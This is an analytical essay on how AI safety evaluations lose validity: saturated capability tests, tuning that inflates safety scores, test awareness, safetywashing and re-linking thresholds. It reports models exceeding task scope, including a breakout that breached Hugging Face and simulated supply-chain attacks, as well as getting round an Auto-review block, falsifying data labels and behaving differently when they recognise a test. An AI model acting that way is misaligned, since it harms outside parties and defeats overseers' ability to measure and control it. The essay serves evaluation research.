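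METR also had few long tasks to test with. In January it had enlarged its set to 228 tasks, of which 31 take an expert 8 hours or more (METR, 2026). According to The Decoder, only five take 16 hours or more. If a model solved all five without cheating, METR could be 95% confident only that it would solve more than about 55% of such tasks. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so the 71-hour and 270-hour figures would have been doubtful even without the cheating.

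METR still had to assess the risk, so it relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. From these it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models on software and research tasks. It did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research or had reached the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

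This conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than a successful rule-out evaluation would have provided. A trend is least helpful when a model improves suddenly, which is when a warning matters most. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

### Tests that developers have outgrown

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy links certain capabilities to certain safeguards. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, one of the policy's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic used two sets of automated tasks to show that its models fell short of this. Opus 4.6 passed the thresholds on most tasks in the first set, which its system card describes as "no longer useful as rule-out evidence". It scored 0.612 on the second set, above the rule-out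 threshold of 0.6.

In place of the tests, Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether better scaffolds and tools could enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the other five and found that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. It reported the result as 0 out of 16.

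Some of the five had contradicted themselves elsewhere in the survey, so there was good reason to ask them again. But the card doesn't describe similar conversations with the other eleven, some of whom might have changed their minds in the opposite direction. Anthropic also didn't set a rule-out threshold for the survey in advance. Even if all 16 people surveyed gave the same answer, about one in six of the wider staff could still disagree.

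In May, METR (2026) reviewed the argument about AI research in Anthropic's February risk report, which also relied on a staff survey. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. Its objections included the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions, and it cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

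Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of scaffolding work. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents, but this time it didn't. It ruled out dramatic acceleration of AI research mainly because of its own daily experience using the model. The model's system card says that such reports are subjective and that trends in performance are "highly noisy and backward-looking".

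In biology, Opus 4.6 was the first Claude model to pass the rule-out thresholds on each of six short computational tasks. It also did better than human experts on another computational test. Anthropic dropped the six tasks before it assessed Mythos Preview, citing problems with their instructions and grading. It gave more weight to expert red teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model, and to uplift trials, which measure how much better people do with the model than without it.

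More than a dozen experts rated, on a scale from 0 to 4, how much Mythos Preview would help someone develop a catastrophic weapon. The median rating was 2, and nobody chose 4. Anthropic had decided to treat a rating of 4 from at least a third of them as a serious sign that the model could help create novel weapons. The ratings are still judgements, but unlike the staff survey, they had a threshold that the model could fail to meet.

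Anthropic also said Opus 4.6 had saturated all its cyber tests. The model solved nearly 100% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, within 30 tries each. Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold to apply, so it added safeguards and looked for harder tests. By September, it was reporting results on ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym. Claude Mythos 5.1 was well ahead of Claude Opus 5 on almost all of Anthropic's cyber tests. The new tests can evidently separate strong models, but a developer still has to decide how low a score must be to be reassuring.

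A developer can avoid some of these difficulties by comparing a new model with one it has already assessed. In May, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 was no more capable than Mythos Preview and that the risk of catastrophe remained low. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 made a similar comparison with Claude Fable 5. Such comparisons save a great deal of work, but any mistake in the older model's assessment carries over to the new one's.

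The comparison also needs tests that can distinguish the models. Epoch AI found that many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were close to saturated, which left little room for a difference to show. The released version of Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw), but some people had used an earlier version in their comparisons, and its cyber abilities were very close to GPT-5.5's.

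### When to stop relying on a test

Developers should stop using a test to rule out a dangerous capability once a model passes the test's threshold with strong elicitation and they have excluded leaked answers and other false successes. This applies even if the model stays below the threshold with the usual scaffold. In the invented hacking test, the 31% result means the developer can no longer cite the 12% result to rule out the capability.

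A test can stop being able to rule out a dangerous capability long before it is saturated. On a set of virology questions, expert virologists averaged 22.1%, which Anthropic used as its threshold. Opus 4.6 scored 48.3% and Mythos Preview scored 57.4%. Both scores are far above the threshold, so the test can't rule out the capability in these models, even though scores could still rise a lot.

The test remains useful for setting a lower bound on a model's capability. If a model scores 31% without cheating, a user with the same resources can get at least that level of performance from it. Anthropic still reports results on some of its old AI research tasks for this sort of comparison. It kept only the tasks with no maximum score, because the others no longer distinguished between its recent models.

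Passing the threshold does not prove that a model is dangerous, because developers often set a rule-out threshold low to get a warning well before the real danger. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as reassuring, one between 50% and 80% as a reason for further tests, and one above 80% as a reason for stronger safeguards. In the hacking example, the developer could study whether the model helps real attackers or simply add the safeguards.

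A developer might also be tempted to keep a test in use by moving its threshold. In the trial where biologists wrote a protocol for recovering a virus, Anthropic first treated an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures as an important warning. By February 2026, after consulting experts, it had lowered the threshold to 1.8 because it thought this better represented the obstacles people would meet in a laboratory. Mythos Preview's average of 4.3 in April would have crossed the old threshold. Anthropic made the change before it published that result, and its reason may well be sound. Readers can judge the change only because the Opus 4.6 card gives both thresholds.

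### Would unlimited elicitation make every model fail?

A critic might object that if evaluators must keep improving their scaffolds, they will eventually get any model past any threshold, and the test will be useless. A team of experts could write a complete attack into the scaffold and have the model type it out, but this would test the experts' skill rather than the model's.

Evaluators can solve this by limiting elicitation to what a particular kind of attacker could manage. AISI considers how skilled different attackers are at getting the most out of a model, how much they know about the subject, and how much computing power they can afford. Suppose the developer in the hacking example is worried about five good programmers with $100,000 and six months. They could easily build the three-week scaffold, but they couldn't get one that took 40 specialists two years unless someone published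 it. Evaluators should also ask what the same attackers could do without the model, which is why uplift trials have a control group.

A model can fail a dangerous-capability test even after serious attempts to make it pass. The virology protocols that Mythos Preview wrote in its scaffold each contained at least three critical failures. On a task to build a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, the model passed 77.2% of the harder tests, below the 90% threshold. A future scaffold might still enable a model to pass either test.

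Later improvements are harder to allow for, because attackers can use scaffolds that did not exist when the developer ran its tests. Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, meaning that developers apply protective measures before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous. METR has also outlined research that could help set the size of this buffer. In the hacking example, if new scaffolds have recently added about 6 points a year, the developer might act at 14% instead of 20%, which would cover roughly the next year. But gains from scaffolds have been too uneven to set the buffer with confidence, so the developer should also repeat the test whenever a much better scaffold appears.

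## Tests for safe behaviour: when tuning makes a model look safer than it is

A high score on a safe-behaviour evaluation is evidence that a model acts safely, for example by refusing harmful requests or staying within the limits of its task. Tuning can inflate this score and lead the developer to take fewer precautions. Tuning a model too hard for a dangerous-capability test has the opposite effect, because the higher score leads the developer to take more precautions than necessary.

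Suppose a company will release a chatbot only if it refuses at least 98% of a set of 500 harmful requests. The chatbot refuses 465 (93%). The company trains it on reworded versions of the 35 requests it answered, and the chatbot then refuses 495 (99%). On 500 new harmful requests, its refusal rate rises only from 93% to 94%. The gain on new requests is one-sixth of the gain on the original set, a transfer ratio of about 0.17.

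A five-point error would be fairly small on a leaderboard, but here the number of failures matters. On the test, the model appears to answer 1 harmful request in 100, when it really answers 6. If users send 100,000 such requests a month, the company expects 1,000 harmful answers and gets 6,000. A small inflation in a safety score distorts the failure rate more when the score is closer to 100%.

Relying on an inflated safety test is also a worse mistake than retiring a sound one. If the company retires a sound test, it has to pay for another, but if it relies on an inflated one, it may release a model that it would otherwise have held back. The case for early retirement is therefore stronger for safety tests than for any other kind of benchmark.

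### Training on the test or its close copies

Many developers generate practice material in much the same way as a safety test, though few would train on the test's exact questions. OpenAI trains its models to resist prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company uses an automated attacker, GPT-Red, both for this training and in evaluations that measure the result. In these evaluations, the share of indirect attacks the model withstood rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra, so failures became about 18 times rarer.

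Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, ran 1,810 attacks of its own. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed fell from 27.0% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra. If the attempts were independent, the chance per attempt would be about 2.1% for Sol and 0.6% for Astra, a 3.5-fold reduction.

Astra is clearly better than Sol on both sets, so the training largely carried over. Its improvement is smaller on Gray Swan's attacks, possibly because some of the gain is specific to GPT-Red. However, Gray Swan's attacks were a curated selection and may just be harder, and Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards switched on.

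OpenAI took more care to separate training from testing when it measured resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). Half the prompts in each fixed test came from an attacker that had produced none of the training data. Another test used attackers that could adapt over several turns and were quite different from those used in training. Astra also did better than earlier models against these attackers, which is good evidence that it had learned more than how to recognise one attacker's style.

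A new model can also look safer than an old one because of how the developer chose the test questions. Suppose two models each answer 100 of 1,000 harmful requests, but their failures are unrelated. On a test of only the first model's 100 failures, the first model would score 0% and the second about 90%, although the two are equally safe. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak prompts came from attackers told to defeat its past models, and the company warns that it expects those models to score lower. Such a test is useful for checking whether the company has fixed old faults, but it exaggerates how much safer the new model is overall.

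### Prompts and filters that some users don't have

A developer can also raise a safety score without changing the model, by adding instructions or a filter. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports how often harmful mistakes occurred on computer tasks chosen to provoke them, with and without Auto-review. Auto-review is a second model that checks an agent's riskier commands and can block them.

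| Model | Without Auto-review | With Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.5% | Not given |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5% | Not given |
| Claude Fable 5 | 18.3% | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |

Without Auto-review, Sol was the worst of the five models. If OpenAI had published only the 4.3% beside its competitor's results, Sol would have looked safer than any of the Claude models. OpenAI instead compared the models in a common scaffold, without the extra protections.

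Instructions had a similar effect in tests in simulated workplaces. OpenAI gives its deployed agents a policy that tells them when to stop and ask the user for approval. This policy cut Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. It did less for Astra, whose overall rate of harmful outcomes fell from 3.4% to 3.0%.

The failure rates measured with protections apply to a customer whose product always includes those protections. OpenAI normally provides Auto-review and the approval policy to people who use Codex or ChatGPT Work. A developer who builds a different product on the same model may leave them out, and the lower failure rates would then make that product look safer than it is. Publishing both sets of figures, as OpenAI did, avoids this problem as long as readers know which set applies to them.

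In another test, OpenAI looked at what models did after Auto-review had blocked a command. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol tried to get round the block in 5% of runs, mostly by trying something very similar, and in 0.3% it exploited gaps in a poorly configured filter. Astra did neither, and it could not have been trained on this test because OpenAI built it after Astra's training had finished.

### Models that recognise a test

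Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can inflate a safety score even if the developer never trained the model on anything like the test, because the model may behave more carefully when a prompt looks like a test.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, studied models' awareness of being tested. During one experimental training run, the share of cases in which the model's reasoning showed this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers also found evidence that believing they were in a test made models less likely to take covert actions.

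By September 2026, the rates were higher. Apollo found that a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest level of reasoning effort, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest level, Astra's rate was 50.6%. OpenAI writes that results affected by reasoning about being tested "can be treated similarly to contaminated evals". In November, OpenAI reported even more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the system card by the blogger thezvi.

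The effect on a score depends on how often the model recognises the test:

observed failure rate = (1 − a) × u + a × w

where a is the share of runs in which the model recognises the test, u is its failure rate when it does not, and w is its failure rate when it does. If the model always behaves well when it recognises a test, w is zero and the rate that matters is u = observed rate / (1 − a). Recognition in half the runs hides half of the failures one would otherwise see. Recognition in 95% of them makes the observed rate 20 times too low.

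In one of Apollo's tasks, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. If Astra recognised the test half the time and always behaved well when it did, its failure rate in the other runs would be 0.34%, still far below Sol's. Test awareness is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference unless Astra recognised the test in about 99.5% of runs, which would bring its failure rate in the remaining runs up to Sol's 36%. Apollo still cautioned that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developer intended), because its test awareness was high and the testing period was short.

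These rates count only what a model writes in its reasoning, so nearly universal awareness of being tested is harder to rule out than it may seem. Souly, Kirk and colleagues' *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* found that a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, but both models could tell tests from real use when asked. Astra also has unusual control over its written reasoning. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, it followed instructions to alter its reasoning in 60.9% of cases in one group of tests, compared with 16.1% for Sol.

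### Making tests harder to recognise

The most direct remedy is to make the test look like real work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had Astra and Sol each continue from there. Another AI system simulated the tools' responses. A monitor then flagged serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times, a difference too large to be due to chance.

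Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. To see whether this explained Astra's better result, OpenAI left out every task where either model had expressed awareness. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% when all tasks were included. If visible awareness had caused the improvement, the gap should have shrunk. However, OpenAI could not use this check to exclude tasks where a model recognised the test without expressing it.

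OpenAI also asked GPT-5.6 Sol to pick the real conversation from each pair of real and simulated ones. Sol chose Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time, while random guessing would give 50%. This suggests the simulation was fairly realistic, although Astra may detect clues that Sol misses.

AISI has built a similar tool for simulating realistic working conditions, but a realistic simulation is of little use if the agent can find the tester's name in it. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes (a closed-off test environment) had identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research, even though AISI had taken countermeasures beforehand.

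### Safetywashing

A safety score can also rise without tuning or awareness, because models have become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) studied this by combining many language models' results on standard capability tests into one capability score per model, using a statistical method that finds the main pattern shared by a set of measurements. It then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking by capability.

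Scores on several well-known benchmarks closely tracked models' general capability. These included TruthfulQA (whether models repeat common misconceptions), ETHICS (moral judgement) and MT-Bench (quality of conversation). On WMDP, which tests knowledge that could help someone make weapons, more capable models looked less safe. Ren and colleagues called it "safetywashing" to present general capability gains as progress on safety, and argued that safety researchers should prefer measures that do not simply rise with capability.

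Safetywashing differs from score inflation because the gain can be real. If a model repeats fewer misconceptions because it knows more, it should also do better on new questions of the same kind, so the gain would have a transfer ratio near 1 and users would benefit. The mistake is to credit the gain to safety work, or to assume that it extends to behaviour that knowledge does not improve.

The method also cannot detect tuning, which could even improve a benchmark's result. If a company trains a weak model on the answers to TruthfulQA, the model moves up the safety ranking but not the capability ranking. The correlation between the two rankings then falls, and the benchmark looks like a better measure of safety. The benchmark's owner needs fresh questions to notice the problem.

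The correlations in *Safetywashing* are for models that developers have since replaced. The relationship between capability and safe behaviour can change, and it can also depend on the test. In September 2026, two tests of whether models stay within their authorised limits ranked the same two models in opposite orders.

### GPT-6 Astra in two tests of scope

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal cybersecurity test and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. To test whether a model would do something similar, OpenAI then adapted some of the hardest problems from ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a designated target and retrieve a piece of text called a flag. It put a second copy of the flag in a nearby service outside the task. A well-behaved model should leave that service alone, however often it fails at the real problem.

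OpenAI's launch post reported near the top that GPT-5.6 Sol had gone beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. The system card gives 55.4% for Sol at maximum reasoning effort. Astra also solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs, so its 0% was not simply the result of refusing to try.

AISI published a very different result on 28 September in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they rely on. In AISI's simulations, Astra completed such an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs and Sol did in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 did so in none, though AISI gave it a smaller set of tests.

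Both organisations switched off the safeguards that normally block harmful cyber activity, so safeguards do not explain the contrast. The tests differed in several other ways:

| | OpenAI's test | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The hardest ExploitGym problems | Difficult simulated challenges in which earlier attempts had failed |
| Forbidden target | A service planted beside the test | Software on a simulated internet |
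| Limits given to the model | Left for the model to infer | Did not mention internet access in the basic version |
| Environment | A cyber exercise with planted weaknesses | Other language models wrote every tool's response |
| What counted | A substantial attack, successful or not | A completed attack |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 6.3% |

Astra did much worse on AISI's test than on OpenAI's, while Sol did much better. A more tempting test should have made both models do worse, so temptation alone doesn't explain the results. Whatever Astra had learned about leaving the planted service alone did not carry over to the simulated internet. This is evidence that safe behaviour transfers weakly between the two tests, but it does not prove that OpenAI tuned Astra to its own test.

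OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to match the test or the Hugging Face incident, although its training does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. Outsiders cannot check this, but the test results are consistent with it. A model that has learned not to cheat on tests might avoid a flag hidden in the test's own systems but still not treat outside software as off limits.

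The wording of the task also made a large difference. In the results in OpenAI's system card, Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when AISI's instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more clearly ruled it out. AISI's later report gives 29.2% rather than 12%, so the rate evidently depends a good deal on how AISI sets up and counts the runs.

Capability may explain part of the gap between the models, since a weaker model could attempt an attack and fail to complete it. It is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because AISI also found that Astra carried out various unsanctioned activities more often. Astra behaved better than the older models in one respect, often asking for permission first, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. However, it sometimes went ahead after receiving only an automated reply.

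Evaluation awareness makes the two results harder to compare because it could have opposite effects on them. A model that recognises OpenAI's planted service as a trap will avoid it and look safer than it is. But if the model recognises that AISI's internet is simulated, it may decide that an attack would hurt nobody, and look more dangerous than it is. AISI names this as the main limitation of its results.

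AISI also has a good reason not to dismiss the behaviour. In earlier incidents, models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their scope. One of AISI's own tests in July accidentally exposed real people and organisations to agents. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

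The 0% result supports only the claim that Astra did not attack two planted services while working on very hard problems. OpenAI says in the system card that the test provides limited evidence about other tasks, but the launch post gives the headline figure without this warning.

OpenAI's internal tests can still reveal problems in a new model. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the company dropped the October release of Astra's successor after the model fell short on staying within scope and reporting its work accurately. The tests would be much less useful if every new model passed them.

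### When to stop citing a high score

A developer could commit to stop using a safe-behaviour test as reassurance if any of three things happens:

1. Someone has used the test in training. This includes reworded questions, scenarios from the same generator, and choosing between training runs by their score on the test. The developer knows about all of these and can record them, without having to estimate how much they inflated the score.
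2. The model does worse on fresh variants. Suppose it fails none of 500 old scenarios and 6 of 500 new ones written by the same method. If the two sets were equally hard, all six failures would fall in the new set only about 1.6% of the time. An earlier model's results can show whether the new scenarios are simply harder.
3. More realistic versions change the model's behaviour. The tester might remove signs of a simulation, use real work as the starting point, or leave out a reminder about what is allowed. A large change in either direction means that the score depends on details that will differ in real use.

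The first trigger should be enough to retire a safety test, even if the other two have not been met, because people may be harmed while the owner waits for evidence that training on the test has inflated the scores. The owner of a coding leaderboard can wait for that evidence.

A test that has reached one of these triggers can still be useful, because a model that fails on scenarios it has practised will probably fail on others too. Developers can keep running the test to check whether old faults have returned, as long as they stop presenting a pass as evidence of general safety.

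A score near 100% should not by itself be a reason to retire a safety test, because the goal of a safety test, unlike that of a capability benchmark, is for every model to pass. OpenAI has retired two older prompt-injection tests because recent models saturated them. Results on new versions of those tests would help show whether the models resist prompt injection in general or have only learned to pass the old ones.

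### Training on known failures

Developers should train models on the failures they find. If a tester discovers that a chatbot gives dangerous advice when someone asks in a particular way, leaving the fault in place to preserve the test would be irresponsible. A rule that discouraged such training would make models worse, although it would improve the measurements.

The solution is to keep two sets of tests. The developer can freely use the development set to find faults, train the model and check repairs, but uses the held-out set only to measure the result. In the chatbot example, the company would train on the 35 requests the model had answered and report the 94% from the new requests. The model would get the full benefit of the training, and the company would know that it had not met its 98% requirement.

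The developer should hold out whole kinds of situation from training, or whole methods of generating attacks, as OpenAI did with some of its jailbreak attackers. In tests of scope, for example, it could train on scenarios about company databases and hold out those about outside software. If it instead writes ten versions of each scenario and divides them at random between the training and held-out sets, the held-out set will contain close copies of scenarios used in training.

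A held-out test also gradually stops being useful if the developer keeps changing the training in response to its results, even if none of its scenarios has entered the training data. The developer then needs new scenarios, preferably from an outside organisation that reports only the overall result until after the release.

This will happen to AISI's test too. OpenAI now knows how Astra failed, and should train its next models not to do the same. If a later model scores 0% in the same simulation, that will be welcome evidence that OpenAI has dealt with a known fault, but it will take other tests to show whether the model stays within its limits elsewhere. Those tests can't all be based on known incidents. AISI says evaluators also need ways to find failures that no earlier model has shown, and calls this an open technical problem.

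## Replacing an evaluation that a safety threshold depends on

Under a typical release rule, a company promises certain safeguards if a model reaches a stated score on a named test. If the company retires the test and changes nothing else, no later model can reach that score, so the rule remains in place but can no longer trigger the safeguards.

In the hacking example, the developer promised to add safeguards if a model solved 20% of a set of 200 tasks. Suppose some of the answers leak, and the developer switches to 200 new, harder tasks. If it keeps the 20% threshold, it weakens its promise, because a model that scored 22% on the old tasks may score only 11% on the new ones. The model is as dangerous as before, but the developer wouldn't have to add safeguards until a much stronger one reached 20%. The opposite mistake is to drop the threshold, as Anthropic did when it replaced its outgrown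 AI research tests with a staff survey.

### The order of the steps

A developer can avoid both mistakes by doing six things in this order:

1. Announce the reason for the change, with the evidence, before testing the next model.
2. Keep the old trigger in force.
3. Run both tests on the same models, with equally strong elicitation.
4. Set the new threshold from those results.
5. State how people should now read past results.
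6. Withdraw the old test.

Between the second step and the last, a model that crosses either threshold gets the safeguards. The old threshold still applies even though the developer has called its test faulty, because leaked answers make a model look more dangerous than it is, and the worst outcome is a few months of unnecessary precautions. Other faults, such as tasks that nobody can solve, make a model look safer than it is. The developer should then stop citing low scores as reassurance immediately, but should still act on high ones. If it can't run the old test, it should apply the safeguards until the new threshold is ready.

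The fifth step depends on what the developer has kept. San Joaquin and colleagues wrote two sample notices. In the one for the original SWE-bench, they declare old results no longer valid for comparison. In the one for SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version, they tell users to leave out the faulty tasks and reassess the models on the rest. The second approach is better for a safety test, because a past result may be the reason a model is on sale without extra safeguards. If the recalculated score crosses the threshold, the developer has to reconsider selling the model without them.

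### Converting the threshold

The fourth step needs a way to convert a score on one test into a score on the other. A simple method, linear linking, matches the averages and the spreads of the two sets of scores:

new = M_new + (S_new / S_old) × (old − M_old)

M is the mean score of the models that took both tests, and S is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely their scores vary. If the old threshold was one standard deviation above the old mean, the new threshold will be one standard deviation above the new mean.

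Suppose the developer runs five models on both hacking tests:

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 2% |
| B | 10% | 6% |
| C | 14% | 7% |
| D | 18% | 9% |
| E | 22% | 11% |
| Mean | 14% | 7% |
| Standard deviation | 5.66 | 3.03 |

The old threshold of 20% becomes

7 + (3.03 / 5.66) × (20 − 14) ≈ 10.2%

Model E is the only model above either the old threshold or the new one. But a score of 10% on 200 tasks has a standard error of about 2 points, so the 10.2% threshold is not exact, and a cautious developer might choose 8% instead. Model D would then need safeguards too, although it was slightly below the old threshold, but the extra caution is probably worth it.

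### Inflated scores and ceilings

The formula gives misleading results if the scores on one of the tests are inflated. Suppose model E had memorised the answers to 20 of the new tasks, so that it scored 21% instead of 11%. The mean and spread of the new scores would both rise, and the converted threshold would go from 10.2% to 15.8%. A later model that hadn't seen the answers could then score 13% and not be flagged, even if it was well past the original danger level.

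If E had memorised 20 of the old tasks instead, its old score would be 32% and the converted threshold would fall to 8.4%. That error only leads to extra precautions. Developers therefore need to check the new test for leaks and faulty graders even more carefully than the old one, even though people have complained about the old one.

Ceilings cause more obvious trouble. Suppose a different test has a threshold of 50%, and the developer waits to replace it until its five newest models score 96%, 97%, 98%, 98% and 99%. On the replacement they score 20%, 35%, 45%, 55% and 70%. Because the old scores hardly vary, the formula turns each point of difference between them into almost 17 points on the new test, and converts the threshold of 50% into about −750%. The developer should have included weaker models that scored near 50% on the old test. A new test can also be too hard. If every model near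 the old threshold scores zero on it, it can't give a warning at the right level.

The formula gives a threshold even when the two tests measure different things. If the new scores of A and E in the table were swapped, the weakest model on the old test would be the strongest on the new one. The means and standard deviations would not change, so the formula would still give 10.2%, but that threshold would be meaningless. Before using the result, the developer has to check that the tests rank the models in roughly the same order.

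### METR's new suite of tasks

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is a research measurement, not a company's release rule. But METR tends to prioritize measuring models when the results will help someone assess their risks, so a change in the measurement can matter for safety. In January 2026, METR replaced Time Horizon 1.0 with Time Horizon 1.1, adding 73 tasks to the original 170, removing 15 and revising 53. Most of the removals and revisions addressed confusing instructions, faulty scoring or tasks that were easy to cheat on. At the same time, METR moved from Vivaria, its own testing software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI.

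On the old suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. In a note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) stressed that the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. On the new suite, the estimate was 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from just under 3 hours to just over 12. The change in the estimate was small compared with that uncertainty. The main benefit was a much lower upper limit, because the new suite had more than twice as many long tasks.

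Other models' estimates changed by very different amounts:

| Model | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-4 (version 0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |

Suppose a company had promised safeguards for models with a time horizon above four hours on the old suite. Time horizons grow by multiplication, so it makes sense to apply the linking formula to their logarithms. With all seven models, the new threshold is 5 hours 53 minutes. Without the two versions of GPT-4, it is 5 hours 8 minutes. Opus 4.5, which was over the old threshold, is over the new one only if the GPT-4 models are left out. Whether the company has to act would therefore depend on two models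 with time horizons of a few minutes, far below the threshold.

Some evidence suggests that such weak models are a poor guide. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models without METR's assumption that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a person needs. Difficulty hardly changed between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, but rose almost steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A company should link its tests using as many models close to the threshold as it can.

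### How METR kept the two series comparable

METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Since it had changed both the tasks and the software, it also tried to separate their effects. It ran five models on the old tasks with both the old software, Vivaria, and the new software, Inspect, and two of them, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with Vivaria. It then ran three models on the new tasks with both, and the estimates were very close (116 and 119 minutes for o3, for instance). METR concluded that the software explained a relatively small share of the changes in its estimates.

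METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so it carried their old values over into the new trend. The time horizon still doubled every 196 days over the whole period since 2019, but this agreement is less impressive because the first three points are identical in both versions. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days in the old version to 131 in the new one. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and accepts that it is now measuring a slightly different quantity.

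METR keeps both versions on its website, along with a dated list of changes, so readers can see which suite a number came from. A company with a safety threshold would also have to state how the change affects the threshold, which METR did not need to do.

METR (2026) described the new suite as already nearly saturated in a progress report for February. Longer tasks are expensive to prepare. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work. METR had successfully timed people on only 5 of the suite's 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

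In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. Tasks like this may be closer to the research work that safety policies are concerned with. But a threshold set on the older suite, mostly automatically graded programming tasks, can't simply be carried over to work that requires judgement. Models may rank differently on the two kinds of task, in which case no formula will convert scores on one into scores on the other.

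### A correction that moves past results

A threshold can also shift when the tasks stay the same and only the calculation changes. METR models a system's chance of completing a task as

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting method included a penalty on large values of β, which made the curves too shallow. For the strongest models, this pushed the 50% point too far out. A curve that passes through 80% at two hours reaches 50% at 8 hours if β is 1, but at 11.3 hours if β is 0.8.

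METR (2026) reported that fixing the mistake cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6's fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. If the safety threshold had been 13 hours, the model would have needed extra safeguards in February but not in March, though it had not changed.

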